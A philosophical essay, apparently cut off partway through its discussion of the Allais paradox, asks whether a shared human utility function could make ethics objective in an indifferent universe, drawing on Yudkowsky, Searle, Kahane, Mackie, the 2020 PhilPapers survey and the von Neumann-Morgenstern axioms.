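# Can a Shared Human Utility Function Be Objective if the Universe Is Indifferent to Human Ethics?

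## The question and the senses of "objective"

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. It concerns what kind of fact an act's rightness would be, if there is such a fact, rather than which acts are right. An old puzzle at the centre of the subject is that people argue about right and wrong as if the arguments had answers, yet physics describes particles, fields and forces with no reference to good or bad. One proposed solution is that humans share a standard of value that settles the answers, and that ethics needs no more objectivity than this. Writers who borrow from decision theory call this standard a shared human utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent's choices as maximising the expected value of that number.

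If a child is lying on a railway track in front of an oncoming train, and a passer-by can pull the child clear without danger to anyone, it is right to do so. Almost nobody disputes this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, uses a version of this example as his standard case in *The Meaning of Right*, an essay from a series that his *Metaethics Sequence* dates mainly to the summer of 2008. In his version, a switch would stop the train. Yudkowsky observes that if the switch ought to be on, then it is right to flip it, and right to pull a string that flips it. Rightness passes backwards along this chain of causes because it is better for the child to live than to die. Stars and atoms have no such preference. Physics can describe every link in the chain, including the train's momentum and the signals in the passer-by's nerves, but even a complete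 physical account would not rank the child's survival above the child's death.

In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky guesses that his reader would drag a child off the train tracks even if there were no moral justification for doing so. He is likely right about most people, but their willingness to save the child doesn't show that it is true that they ought to. The metaethical question is whether a passer-by who sees the child, doesn't care and walks on has made a mistake, and if so, about what.

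### The argument from indifference

A doubter can put the case against the shared standard in four steps:

1. Apart from minds, the universe values nothing.
2. A value claim is objective only if it is true attitude-independently, that is, true whatever anyone wants, feels or judges, even after ideal reflection.
3. A shared human utility function depends on human minds.
4. So a shared human utility function is not objective.

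The conclusion follows almost entirely from premises (2) and (3). If an objective standard must be true regardless of what anyone feels, and this standard depends on what humans feel, then it is not objective, whatever the rest of the universe is like. Premise (1) addresses the reply that human values might depend on human minds and still match something outside them, as a map depends on the cartographer's mind and can still be right about a coastline. If the universe contains no values apart from minds, there would seem to be nothing for human values to match.

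The words "apart from minds" rule out less than they seem to, though, because the child has a mind too. Someone can hold that the child's terror is bad whatever any onlooker thinks of it. On that view, the terror depends on the child's mind, but its badness doesn't depend on anyone's approval or disapproval. So premise (1) could be true even if some values don't depend on what anyone thinks of them.

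Philosophers reject different steps of the argument. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so the rescue would be right even if every human came to scorn it. Those who look for an external ground of value, in a god, the structure of the world or irreducible normative truths, deny premise (1), or at least deny that a universe that values nothing must contain no value.

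Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to describe attitude-independent values, but they think no such values exist and the claims are therefore false. They can accept every step of the argument, as J. L. Mackie did in his attack on objective values, and they conclude that "the rescue is right" is false in roughly the way "the witch cast a spell" is.

Subjectivists hold that the attitudes of some person or group make moral claims true. These may be people's actual attitudes or the idealised ones they would have if they were better informed, more coherent or more reflective. Subjectivists who defend the shared standard will usually deny premise (2), because they think a standard that depends on minds is still objective enough if many people share it and it isn't up to any one of them.

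Constructivists hold that moral claims are true when they follow from the standpoint of a valuing agent or from a correct procedure of practical reasoning. They too deny premise (2), because reasoning can go wrong, so its results can be correct or incorrect even if no value exists apart from reasoners.

One variety of subjectivism disputes premise (3) instead. Its defenders use actual human values to pick out a standard, then apply that same standard to other possible situations, including ones in which human values are different. Yudkowsky treats the word "fair" in a similar way in *By Which It May Be Judged*. He wants to talk about a particular logical entity, something to do with equal division, whatever people call it. Someone who hears the word and thinks of something else has made no error, but is thinking of a different entity. If this is the right model for ethics, human minds explain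 why people care about this standard and not another, but its verdicts depend on minds no more than the answer to a sum does.

### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* how philosophers divide over these positions. They invited 7,685 philosophers to take an online survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The figures below come from the survey's website, PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The first two rows come from one question, which 1,719 people answered, and the other five from a more detailed question with 1,024 answers.

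| Position | Accept or lean toward | Chose this answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.07% | 61.55% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | 25.77% |
| Naturalist realism | 31.64% | 28.13% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.56% | 24.22% |
| Constructivism | 20.80% | 17.68% |
| Expressivism | 10.64% | 8.20% |
| Error theory | 5.27% | 3.91% |

Naturalist realists think moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about suffering, while non-naturalists think moral facts are a separate kind of fact. Expressivists think moral sentences express attitudes rather than describe anything.

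Subjectivism has no row because the survey did not offer it as an answer. This omission matters here because subjectivism is one of the two views that most naturally accommodate a shared human standard. A subjectivist could choose anti-realism on the broad question and a related view on the finer one, or write in an alternative on either. The website lists 12.68 per cent of the answers to the broad question and 17.87 per cent of those to the finer one as "other", but does not show how many came from subjectivists. On the survey's question about whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective, 25 respondents wrote in "intersubjective", which suggests that some philosophers find the two options too narrow.

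Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,067 accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 1,185 accepted or leaned toward atheism. At least 467 people must therefore be in both groups, which is about 44 per cent of the realists. So many philosophers think that no god cares about the child on the track and that rescuing the child is still right.

The survey results don't settle who is correct. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat them as a guide to truth because they find it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Respondents chose whether to take part, and a large majority worked in the analytic tradition. The website also prints the broad question simply as "moral realism" or "moral anti-realism", so a constructivist could honestly have answered either way.

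### Four meanings of one word

Premise (2) equates objectivity with attitude-independence. People who call a claim objective may mean any of at least four things:

- attitude-independence: the claim is true whatever anyone wants, feels or judges, even after ideal reflection;
- correctness: the question has a correct answer, which individuals can get wrong;
- agreement: people concur on the answer;
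- categorical authority: the claim gives every rational agent a reason to act, whatever that agent cares about.

Five claims from outside ethics show how far these meanings can separate.

| Claim | Attitude-independence | Correctness | Agreement | Categorical authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has a toothache | No | Yes | Sometimes | Disputed |
| This note is worth twenty dollars | No | Yes | Yes | No |
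| This tomato is red | Disputed | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A bishop moves only diagonally | No | Yes | Yes, among players | No |
| 7 is prime | Yes, on most views | Yes | Yes, among those who understand it | No |

Whether Ann has a toothache depends on what she feels, because a toothache exists only if somebody feels it. But the claim that she has one is not a matter of opinion, since a colleague who thinks she is faking to get the afternoon off is mistaken. Whether Ann could be mistaken about her own ache is a harder question. The truth of the claim doesn't depend on agreement either, because her tooth would still hurt if she told no one and her whole office believed she was fine. Whether her pain gives a stranger a reason to help her is a moral question of the same kind as the one about the railway, so her case cannot serve as a neutral example of authority.

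The banknote's value depends far more on agreement. A person who takes a twenty for a five is wrong, but if everyone stopped accepting the currency, the note would be worthless. One person can therefore be wrong about its value in a way that the whole community cannot. Also, only people who want what the note can buy have a reason to pick it up, so a hermit who grows his own food and never trades can leave it on the ground without being irrational.

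Whether colour is objective is contested. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the American philosopher John Searle (1995) notes that how a surface scatters light does not depend on whether anyone looks, and that people have colour experiences when the light reaches them, but that many thinkers since the seventeenth century have taken an object's redness to exist only relative to observers. He does not try to settle the matter. On any of the usual theories, someone who judges a tomato's colour under a green lamp can be wrong. Redness may depend on how people see, but nobody thinks it depends on what they want.

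People made the chess rule about bishops and could change it. Under the existing rules, however, a bishop that starts on a dark square can never reach a light one, whatever the players want. A different result would require a different game. The defender of a fixed moral standard hopes to show that ethics has the same structure, in which logic determines what follows from the rules people choose.

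Philosophers disagree about what numbers such as 7 are, and whether they exist at all. In the same 2020 survey, 38.38 per cent leaned toward Platonism about abstract objects, the view that things such as numbers exist, and 41.85 per cent toward nominalism, the view that they do not. Neither camp thinks that 7's divisors depend on what anyone wants. The table includes the qualifier "on most views" because a minority of philosophers of mathematics take mathematical objects to be mental constructions, though they too deny that mathematical results depend on preference.

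Every entry in the correctness column is "yes", so that kind of objectivity is easy to achieve. The authority column has no "yes", because even the primality of 7, which is as independent of human feeling as a truth can be, gives nobody a reason to do anything. So a moral truth written into the universe might not automatically bind the people who discovered it. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Moral Void* against people who find the meaning of life in some cosmic trend. If the trend continued but stopped being moral, they would have no reason to keep following it, since its authority over them came only from their existing belief that it was right.

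We can apply the same tests to the rescue, supposing that a shared human standard makes it right. The passer-by who leaves the child there to avoid spoiling a walk is wrong by a standard he holds himself. People agree about this case as widely as they do about anything in ethics. The claim that the rescue is right is not attitude-independent, unless the fixed-standard reply to premise (3) succeeds. Whether the claim has authority over an agent who shares none of the standard is an open question, and the five examples offer no precedent for answering it.

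### Searle's distinction

Searle's work on money and other institutions gives the defender of the shared standard a more precise way to resist premise (2). He argues that "objective" and "subjective" each have two senses, which people confuse. The epistemic sense applies to judgments. The claim that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 is epistemically objective, because the facts that make it true or false do not depend on anyone's attitudes. The claim that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens is epistemically subjective. The ontological sense applies to the way things exist. A mountain is ontologically objective because it exists whether or not anyone perceives it, while a pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only when it is felt.

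The two distinctions are independent. Searle's statement that he has a pain in his lower back is epistemically objective, because no observer's opinion makes it true, but the pain itself is ontologically subjective. The judgment that Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney is epistemically subjective, although the mountains are ontologically objective.

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, applies this to a twenty-dollar bill. The bill is money because people intend it to be money and think that it is, not because of the paper's physics and chemistry. His rough test is whether a fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon passes this test, but the bill's value does not. The test is rough because conscious attitudes also fail it, even though the fact that someone holds an attitude does not depend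 on what others think about it. Searle concludes that ontological subjectivity does not rule out epistemic objectivity. If it did, he says, the social sciences would be impossible, since prices and elections exist only through human attitudes and economists still discover things about them.

So the inference from "depends on human minds" to "not objective" is invalid if "objective" has its epistemic sense, which is close to what the previous list calls correctness. This gives the shared standard only limited support, because Searle does not place morality among the epistemically objective things. He introduces objective facts as those that are not a matter of anyone's preferences, evaluations or moral attitudes, and his stock examples of epistemic subjectivity are comparisons of value. He counts the statement that earthquakes are bad for real estate values as epistemically objective and the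 statement that the moon is beautiful tonight as epistemically subjective, although both are observer-relative and so depend on people. The obvious difference is that house prices provide a public measure. The example of money cannot show that human values also provide a measure definite enough to settle disputes, so a defender of the shared standard has to show this another way.

Money is also an awkward model for morality because collective acceptance can create terrible institutional facts. Where slavery was legal, it was an epistemically objective fact that one person owned another, as easy to check as the ownership of a house, but this did not make it right. If human attitudes make moral claims true, they must do so through something other than the kind of acceptance that turns paper into currency.

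"Shared" is also ambiguous. People can hold an attitude collectively, as a "we", as when a violinist plays her part in an orchestra's performance of a symphony. Searle calls this collective intentionality and avoids the word "intersubjective", saying he has never seen a clear explanation of it. People can also share a trait that each of them has separately, such as a blood group. Money depends on collective attitudes, but a shared human utility function might only need to be a trait that each person has separately. It could then exist without anyone accepting it or even knowing about it.

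Medicine may offer a closer parallel than money does. Searle argues that it is an intrinsic fact of nature that the heart pumps blood, but that calling this its function presupposes that survival is worth having. On his view, if people thought the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the noisier heart would be the better heart. Many biologists and philosophers disagree. Larry Wright defined functions by their causes, without mentioning anybody's values. On his definition, pumping is the heart's function if hearts are there because they pump and the pumping results from their being there. Searle replies that a purely causal definition leaves out what people mean when they speak of heart disease, or of better and worse hearts.

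If Searle is right, cardiology rests on a value that nearly everyone holds and no parliament enacted, but a cardiologist can still misdiagnose a patient. In his example, though, people who valued death and extinction above all else would say that cancer performs an important function, and no further fact about the tumour would prove them wrong.

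## What it means to call the universe indifferent

The argument from indifference starts from the premise that, apart from minds, the universe values nothing. People often put this more briefly by calling the universe indifferent, but they may mean at least four things by it:

- no concern: the universe doesn't care what happens to us;
- no preference: the universe doesn't favour one way of living over another;
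- no alignment: the causes at work in the world don't steer events towards what is good;
- no value in the basic description: a complete account of the world's fundamental ingredients and laws would not mention good or bad.

An atheist will probably accept all four claims, with some reservations about alignment. But only the claim about the basic description threatens the objectivity of ethics, and it does so only when combined with further premises.

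### Concern and preference

In *Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning*, the philosopher Brooke Alan Trisel distinguishes two kinds of indifference, a lack of concern and a lack of preference. The French novelist Albert Camus wrote of the universe's "unreasonable silence" in response to human desires for happiness, meaning and justice, and Trisel takes this silence to be a lack of concern. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that "omnipotent matter" rolls on "blind to good and evil", which Trisel takes to mean that the universe does not prefer one to the other. A universe could in principle have either attitude without the other. For instance, it might pity the victims of a hurricane but have no preference about how they live.

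Trisel thinks that people who resent the universe's indifference should first ask why it is indifferent. He imagines that Mary is angry at Joan for ignoring her. If Joan has been in a coma since a car accident, Mary's anger is misplaced. Anger at the universe is misplaced too, because the universe isn't sentient. An essay from the University of Colorado uses the word "indifferent" more strictly, and says that something with no capacity for caring "neither cares nor remains indifferent".

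The universe's lack of care could matter even if nobody is to blame for it, just as a lack of rain matters to farmers. But would anything change if the universe did care? In *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane imagines a universe that cares deeply about particles moving in certain fixed patterns. It is hard to believe that its caring would make those patterns good. Kahane asks why, if caring can create value, it isn't enough that we care about ourselves and each other. He also asks why a cosmic being should care about us if we don't already matter.

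Trisel raises the same difficulty for preferences by adapting a dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Suppose the universe prefers that people act in a certain way. If the action is right only because the universe prefers it, then torturing a child would be right if the universe happened to prefer that. If the universe prefers the action because it is right, then something other than that preference makes it right. Some theists reply that a perfectly loving God could not command cruelty, but Trisel points out that this reply does not work for the universe, which is not perfect.

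A universe with concerns and preferences would therefore be one more valuer. Its attitudes would raise the same questions as human attitudes, so ethics is no less objective if the universe has none.

### The mismatch between world and value

Kahane doubts that people who complain about the universe's indifference want it to contain more caring. Benevolent aliens might already be watching every human life, sad at our pains and glad at our triumphs, but this would not answer the complaint. When a child dies of cancer, people object to the death itself, not to a lack of others who care about it. Kahane reads Russell's line about blind matter as a complaint that events follow causal laws that operate regardless of good and evil.

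Kahane describes three ways in which a world could match value. Suppose no child in some world ever dies of disease. A benevolent force might be preventing the deaths because they would be bad, which Kahane would call grounded correspondence. The children might have been extraordinarily lucky, which would be de facto correspondence. Or they might have immune systems that kill every germ, which would be dispositional correspondence. Biology would explain why they stay healthy, and the goodness of health would play no part in the explanation.

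Our world has some dispositional correspondence, meaning that it tends towards the good to some degree. Natural selection isn't guided by value, but it has produced creatures that can feel pleasure, learn and love each other. It has also produced predation, starvation and disease. So the complaint about indifference can't be that the world never tends towards the good. Kahane thinks the complaint is mainly about horrific suffering that is undeserved and uncompensated, in a world whose causes make such suffering common.

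To complain that the world falls short is to compare what happens with what would be better, which requires a standard of value that ranks, for example, a child's recovery above her death. As Kahane says, matter could not be blind to good and evil if nothing were good or evil. The mismatch between what happens and what would be better therefore can't show that there is no good or evil.

Kahane notes that even a robust realism about value doesn't entail that the world corresponds to value. A realist can hold that agony is bad and that nothing in the laws of nature depends on its badness. So there is little reason to accept that values would shape events if they were real. A sceptic might rely on that premise to argue, without presupposing values, that values aren't real because they don't shape events.

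The standard behind the complaint doesn't have to be attitude-independent, either. A shared human utility function would rank a world with fewer dying children above this one, so anyone who held it could complain that the actual world does badly, just as a realist could. An error theorist can dislike the world as much as they do, but can't say that it is morally worse than it might have been.

Kahane then argues that it would be a mistake to wish for a universe that was not indifferent. If such a universe contained everything ours does, including plague and slavery, but had a hidden purpose that justified it all, then wishing for it would mean wishing for slavery to be justified. Kahane compares this to wishing for a world in which Nazi ideology is correct. The events of that world might be good by the standards of that ideology, but we have no reason to judge them by those standards. If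 the universe instead contained no such horrors, its history would have differed from ours since early in evolution, and neither we nor the victims whose suffering prompted the wish would have existed.

The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than the first. It shows that the better universe would not have been better for anyone who actually exists, except those whose lives are not worth living. Kahane accepts that it would still be far better impersonally. The first half matters more for metaethics because it illustrates that people evaluate worlds unlike their own by the values they actually have, not the values that would hold there. A realist will say that these are the true values, but a subjectivist with a fixed standard can judge the other world in the same way, so the practice favours neither view.

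### Size and significance

People who complain that the universe is indifferent often complain about its size too. The observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across and contains around 300 sextillion stars, according to figures cited in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013). Kahane argues that such figures have no bearing on whether value is objective. If the natural world has no room for objective value, that would be true even if the universe were the size of a matchbox. Any objective value that does exist would exist however large and silent the universe is.

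In *The Absurd* (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues against concluding that our lives are absurd because they are small and brief. People say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that, by the same reasoning, nothing in a million years matters now, so it doesn't matter now that our actions won't matter then. He also asks whether a life that is absurd at seventy years would be any less absurd if it lasted forever, or if we filled the universe.

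Nagel does think that human life is absurd, but for a different reason. People can't help taking their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and see that whatever they take seriously is open to doubt. A person could have that doubt without knowing any astronomy. He also denies that every justification needs a further one. For example, it is reasonable to stop a child from putting a hand on a hot stove, even if doing so serves no larger purpose.

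Kahane suggests that so many people feel diminished by the night sky because they are worried about significance, which he distinguishes from value. Something is significant if it has or brings about enough value to merit attention, given everything else in view. Someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident shouldn't fuss over a stain on a suit, though the stain is as bad as it was before. Likewise, a person's pain is as bad in a huge universe as in a tiny one, but it might deserve a smaller share of attention if the huge universe were full of people in pain.

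Most of the universe is empty and, as far as anyone knows, contains nothing of value. A supernova that harms nobody makes no difference to value. Kahane concludes that if life on Earth is the only sentient life, it has immense cosmic significance. If the universe contains countless other civilisations, human beings account for much less of the total value, though they are no less valuable in themselves.

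None of this shows where value comes from. Kahane criticises the British philosopher Bernard Williams for dismissing cosmic significance on the ground that there is no point of view except ours. Kahane understands the cosmic standpoint as only a comparison that leaves nothing out. We could make that comparison even if human attitudes were the source of all value, just as a philosopher who thinks people invented mathematics can still calculate the age of the universe.

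### Physics without values

The claim that the world's basic description contains no values is more serious, but it doesn't prove much by itself. A complete physical description of the world would not include toothaches or banknotes either. Toothaches still exist, because physical facts about nerves, or facts that depend on them, can make it true that somebody has one. Naturalist realists think that such facts can also make it true that something is bad. To rule this out, an opponent has to show that nothing in the physical world could amount to value.

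The best-known attempt is by the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Before arguing against objective values, he has to show that there is a real question about whether they exist. The British philosopher R. M. Hare had described two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, but one has values built into its fabric and the other has lost them. Hare saw no difference between them. Mackie finds two. In the first world, something backs up at least some of what people care about. People there could also come to care about something new just by finding out how things are, while in the second world their feelings would have to change as well.

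The contrast is weaker if people already share a standard. A woman who thinks pain is bad may learn that fish feel pain and start to care about fish. She has learned something about what her standard requires, and she could have been wrong about it. But in Hare's second world, she can't learn that anything outside her standard supports it.

Mackie considers that decisive. He says that agreement in people's attitudes would give "intersubjective values, but intersubjectivity is not objectivity". If by objectivity he means independence from attitudes, he is plainly right, since a universal taste for sugar doesn't make sweetness good in itself. But his remark doesn't settle whether a shared standard could give moral questions correct answers.

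Mackie's argument from relativity runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between groups within one society.
2. If there were objective values, many of these differences would have to come from people perceiving the values badly.
3. It is more likely that the differences come from people's different ways of life.
4. So there are probably no objective values.

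Mackie concedes that the variation is in itself only "a fact of anthropology" and entails nothing about ethics, so the argument depends mostly on its third premise. He thinks that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. He also thinks that scientific disagreements usually result from inadequate evidence, but it is hard to explain disagreements about marriage that way.

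The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* describes two strategies for resisting the argument. The first denies that the disagreement is really moral or deep. For example, people who kill their elderly parents because they believe the dead keep their present bodies in an afterlife may love their parents as much as anyone does. The second accepts that the disagreement is deep but denies that error theory explains it best. Mackie anticipates the appeal to common principles and replies that people often react at once to a particular act with approval or disgust, without deriving their judgment from any general principle.

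This dispute does little to support a shared human standard. Deep moral disagreement would count against a shared standard at least as strongly as against objective values. Shallow disagreement would remove Mackie's objection, but it wouldn't show that values are objective, because a common biology could also explain the agreement.

Mackie's second argument, the argument from queerness, doesn't depend on disagreement. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* sets out the standard reading, applied to moral obligation, in steps like these:

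1. Part of what "moral obligation" means is something objectively prescriptive.
2. So if there are moral obligations, they are objectively prescriptive.
3. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
4. So there are no moral obligations.

Mackie calls a value "objectively prescriptive" if it is independent of anyone's attitudes and has a built-in demand for action. Lecture notes from a 2018 Harvard course describe such a value as having "to-be-doneness" built in. Mackie's model is Plato's Form of the Good, an eternal reality outside all minds. Plato thought that philosophers who knew the Form would pursue it whatever their other inclinations, and could therefore hold unlimited power.

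Mackie gives several arguments for the third premise. The metaphysical argument is that objectively prescriptive things would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". The epistemological argument is that we would need a faculty quite unlike sight or inference to detect them. He also asks how such values could be connected to ordinary facts. When people say that an act is wrong because it is deliberately cruel, Mackie wants to know what in the world this "because" stands for.

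How strange the values are depends on what they are supposed to do. If recognising an obligation is always enough to move a person to act, then the passer-by who admits that he ought to save the child but walks on is impossible. Many realists think he is possible, so they give up the claim about motivation. They still hold that obligations have categorical authority, meaning that they bind people whatever those people want. This is less strange, but nothing in physics resembles it either.

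Strangeness doesn't prove that something is unreal. Quantum entanglement is strange, and physicists accept it because experiments support it. The queerness argument is strong only if we can explain people's moral beliefs without objective values, for instance by evolution and upbringing, because then we would have no need to accept anything so strange.

Someone who defends the shared standard can accept Mackie's third premise and reject the first. Kalf illustrates the first premise with a person who says that giving to the poor is obligatory. On Mackie's analysis, that person describes the giving as objectively prescriptive. Perhaps many people do mean this. Even if nothing has that property, it doesn't follow that their claims are false, because people can keep using a word after they give up a belief that once went with it.

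Moral words might work like "witch" or like "simultaneous". When people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches. Before Einstein, people assumed that whether two distant events happened at the same time didn't depend on who was measuring. Physicists now think it depends on a frame of reference, but they didn't conclude that distant events are never simultaneous. An error theorist thinks authority over every agent is as essential to "right" as magic is to "witch", while a subjectivist thinks people can give up the idea of that authority and still talk about right and wrong.

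Mackie may have been closer to the subjectivist than his reputation suggests. On the standard interpretation, he thought moral values would have to be objective to exist at all, but *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* rejects that interpretation. The later chapters of Mackie's book defend substantive moral claims, which would be odd if he thought all such claims were false.

### Numbers and reasons to believe

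Physicists don't detect numbers or reasons for belief, yet few people conclude that 7 isn't prime or that evidence gives nobody a reason to believe anything. If numbers and reasons are legitimate without being part of the physical world, values might be too. Mackie called this looking for "companions in guilt" and considered it the realist's best move. He found an early version in the eighteenth-century Welsh philosopher Richard Price, who argued that our ideas of number, identity and causation, like our idea of right, can't come from the senses.

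Mackie answered by going through the companions one at a time. He thought that an empiricist could account for most of them, and that his argument against objective values should also apply to any that an empiricist could not account for.

Numbers are a poor comparison for moral values in two respects. First, physicists use numbers constantly, and the laws of motion are very hard to state without mathematics. Many philosophers take this as evidence that numbers exist. The American philosopher Hartry Field disagreed and tried to restate Newton's theory of gravity without numbers in *Science Without Numbers* (1980), but the difficulty of doing so shows how much the theory depends on mathematics. The theory makes no reference to badness. Second, truths about numbers give nobody a reason to act. The comparison therefore helps a view such as Yudkowsky's, on which rightness is a logical standard,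 only by suggesting that a claim can be true without describing anything in space.

Reasons to believe are much closer to moral reasons. If an X-ray shows that a footballer's ankle is broken, he has a reason to believe it is broken, however badly he wants to play on Saturday. This reason seems to have the categorical authority that Mackie found queer. Terence Cuneo, an American philosopher, argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that the objections to moral facts apply equally to facts about what we have reason to believe, so anyone who rejects moral facts should reject facts about reasons for belief too. He thinks that would be absurd and concludes that there are moral facts. His argument is particularly awkward for error theorists, because they present their own arguments as reasons to believe error theory.

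Jonas Olson, a Swedish philosopher, accepts the parallel in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) but concludes the opposite, that there are no irreducibly normative reasons of either kind. This isn't self-contradictory, because an argument for error theory could have true premises and a valid form, and its conclusion would then be true even if nobody had a reason to believe it. Still, the view is hard to accept. It implies that there is no more irreducibly normative reason against the footballer who ignores the X-ray than against the doctor who reads it.

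Other opponents of moral realism try to explain reasons to believe in more ordinary terms. The X-ray makes it very probable that the ankle is broken. If "he has a reason to believe it" means only this, or means that the standards of good inquiry support the belief, then there is nothing mysterious about having a reason. Derek Parfit, who thought nothing would matter without irreducible normative truths, would have said that this explanation leaves out the reason itself. But it keeps most of what doctors and footballers need from the idea of a reason.

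It also helps the defender of a shared human standard. If a claim about reasons for belief can be true relative to the standards of inquiry, then "there is a reason to save the child" could be true relative to a human standard of value. The error theorist would need to explain why only the moral claim has to mean something stronger. However, accurate beliefs help with almost any aim, so even a footballer who cares only about winning has a use for the X-ray, but an agent can pursue many aims successfully without caring about children. The standards of inquiry therefore matter to a wider range of agents than a human moral standard would, even if neither has categorical authority.

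### From no value to value zero

Even if Mackie is right that there are no objective values, it does not follow that nothing has any value. Some people make this inference, then wrongly infer that everything has value zero, and therefore that it makes no difference whether the child on the railway track lives or dies.

Kahane argues against Williams that "nothing has value" follows from "there is no objective value" only with a further premise about what value is. If being valuable just means being an object of our concern, then plenty of things are valuable in a world with no objective values. If it means being objectively valuable, then nothing in such a world is valuable, however much people care. The absence of objective value doesn't settle which account is correct. So even if Mackie's attack on objective values succeeds, it doesn't refute someone who holds the first account.

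The step from "nothing has value" to "everything has value zero" fails for a different reason. If a utility function *u* describes an agent's choices, then so does any function *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome, for example, doesn't change what the agent will do. The zero point is a convention, as it is for temperature in Celsius, so we learn nothing from one outcome having value zero. But if every outcome has value zero, we learn that they all tie. An agent with this utility function would be just as willing to leave the child on the track as to pull her clear.

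That agent is indifferent in the economists' sense, like someone who enjoys strawberry and vanilla ice cream equally. A star is indifferent in another sense, because it doesn't rank the child's life and her death at all, even as equals. Camus confuses the two senses when he writes that if all experiences are indifferent, that of duty "is as legitimate as any other". Calling two things equally legitimate compares them by a standard of legitimacy. If there is no such standard, duty is neither more legitimate than cruelty nor equally legitimate.

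Error theorists deny that it is wrong for the passer-by to leave the child, but they shouldn't conclude that he is morally permitted to, if that means some moral standard allows it. On their view no such standard exists. He still cares about whatever he cared about before, which for almost anyone would include the child's life.

The universe's indifference doesn't give the passer-by grounds for despair either. Kahane points out that if nothing matters, then it doesn't matter that nothing matters. If the passer-by stays on the path because the universe is neutral, he is treating a missing value as zero, like someone who reads a gap in a weather record as a temperature of zero.

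## Whether humans share a utility function

Humans can settle moral questions by appealing to a shared standard of value only if they have one. Calling this standard a utility function also assumes that their preferences meet the strict conditions needed for a utility function to describe them. Many people's preferences seem to break these conditions, so it isn't obvious that even one person has a utility function.

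### What it takes to have a utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A mixture of two lotteries is also a lottery, since someone could toss a coin to decide which of the two to play. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It has four axioms:

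- completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if the agent likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, then the agent likes *p* at least as much as *r*;
- continuity: if the agent prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, then the agent prefers some mixture of *p* and *r* to *q*, and prefers *q* to some other mixture of *p* and *r*;
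- independence: if the agent prefers *p* to *q*, then the agent prefers a mixture of *p* with any third lottery to the same mixture of *q* with that lottery.

People seem to break all of these axioms. A student who can't choose between training as a nurse and training as a cellist may look indifferent, but if she were, a small grant for the nursing course would decide the matter, and it may not. Someone who prefers pie to cake, cake to ice cream and ice cream to pie would pay a little for each swap and end up with the dessert she started with and less money. A parent may say that no sum of money could justify even a tiny risk to a child's life. Continuity implies that some tiny risk is worth taking for an extra dollar, and parents do accept small risks to save money when they drive their children across town to buy cheaper shoes.

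Li's version of continuity is too strong. It applies even when *p* and *q* are equally good, and in that case it requires the agent to prefer a mixture of *p* and something worse to *p* itself, which violates independence. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy Li's axioms as written. The usual version, given above, avoids the problem. A computer check of the proof would not detect it, because such a check only tests whether the proof follows from the axioms, not whether they are the ones the author needed.

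If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, then there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

We can find the function by asking questions. Suppose a traveller's best outcome is a week in Rome, her worst is a week at home, and a week in Leeds is somewhere in between. We give Rome the value 1 and home the value 0, then ask what chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, she would like exactly as much as going to Leeds for certain. If she says 70 per cent, Leeds has the value 0.7. Continuity ensures that such a percentage exists, and independence ensures that these values also predict her choices between more complicated lotteries.

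Any function *u'* = *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, describes the same preferences as *u*, and the theorem shows that no other function does. The traveller's values of 0, 0.7 and 1 could just as well be 10, 24 and 30, with *a* = 20 and *b* = 10. In both cases Leeds is seven-tenths of the way from home to Rome. So if another traveller's function gives Rome a value of 1,000, it doesn't follow that he wants to go there more than the first traveller does. Two people have the same utility function, in the sense that matters for the theorem, if and only if they rank all lotteries the same way.

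### Allais's choices

People most famously violate the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people answer in a way no utility function allows. The first is between A, a million dollars for certain, and B, an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11 per cent chance of a million, and D, a 10 per cent chance of five million, both of which otherwise pay nothing.

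Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk losing a sure million. They also choose D over C, because the chances are nearly equal and the prize is much bigger. But suppose we draw one of a hundred numbered tickets to decide what each option pays, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
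| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If one of the first 89 tickets comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

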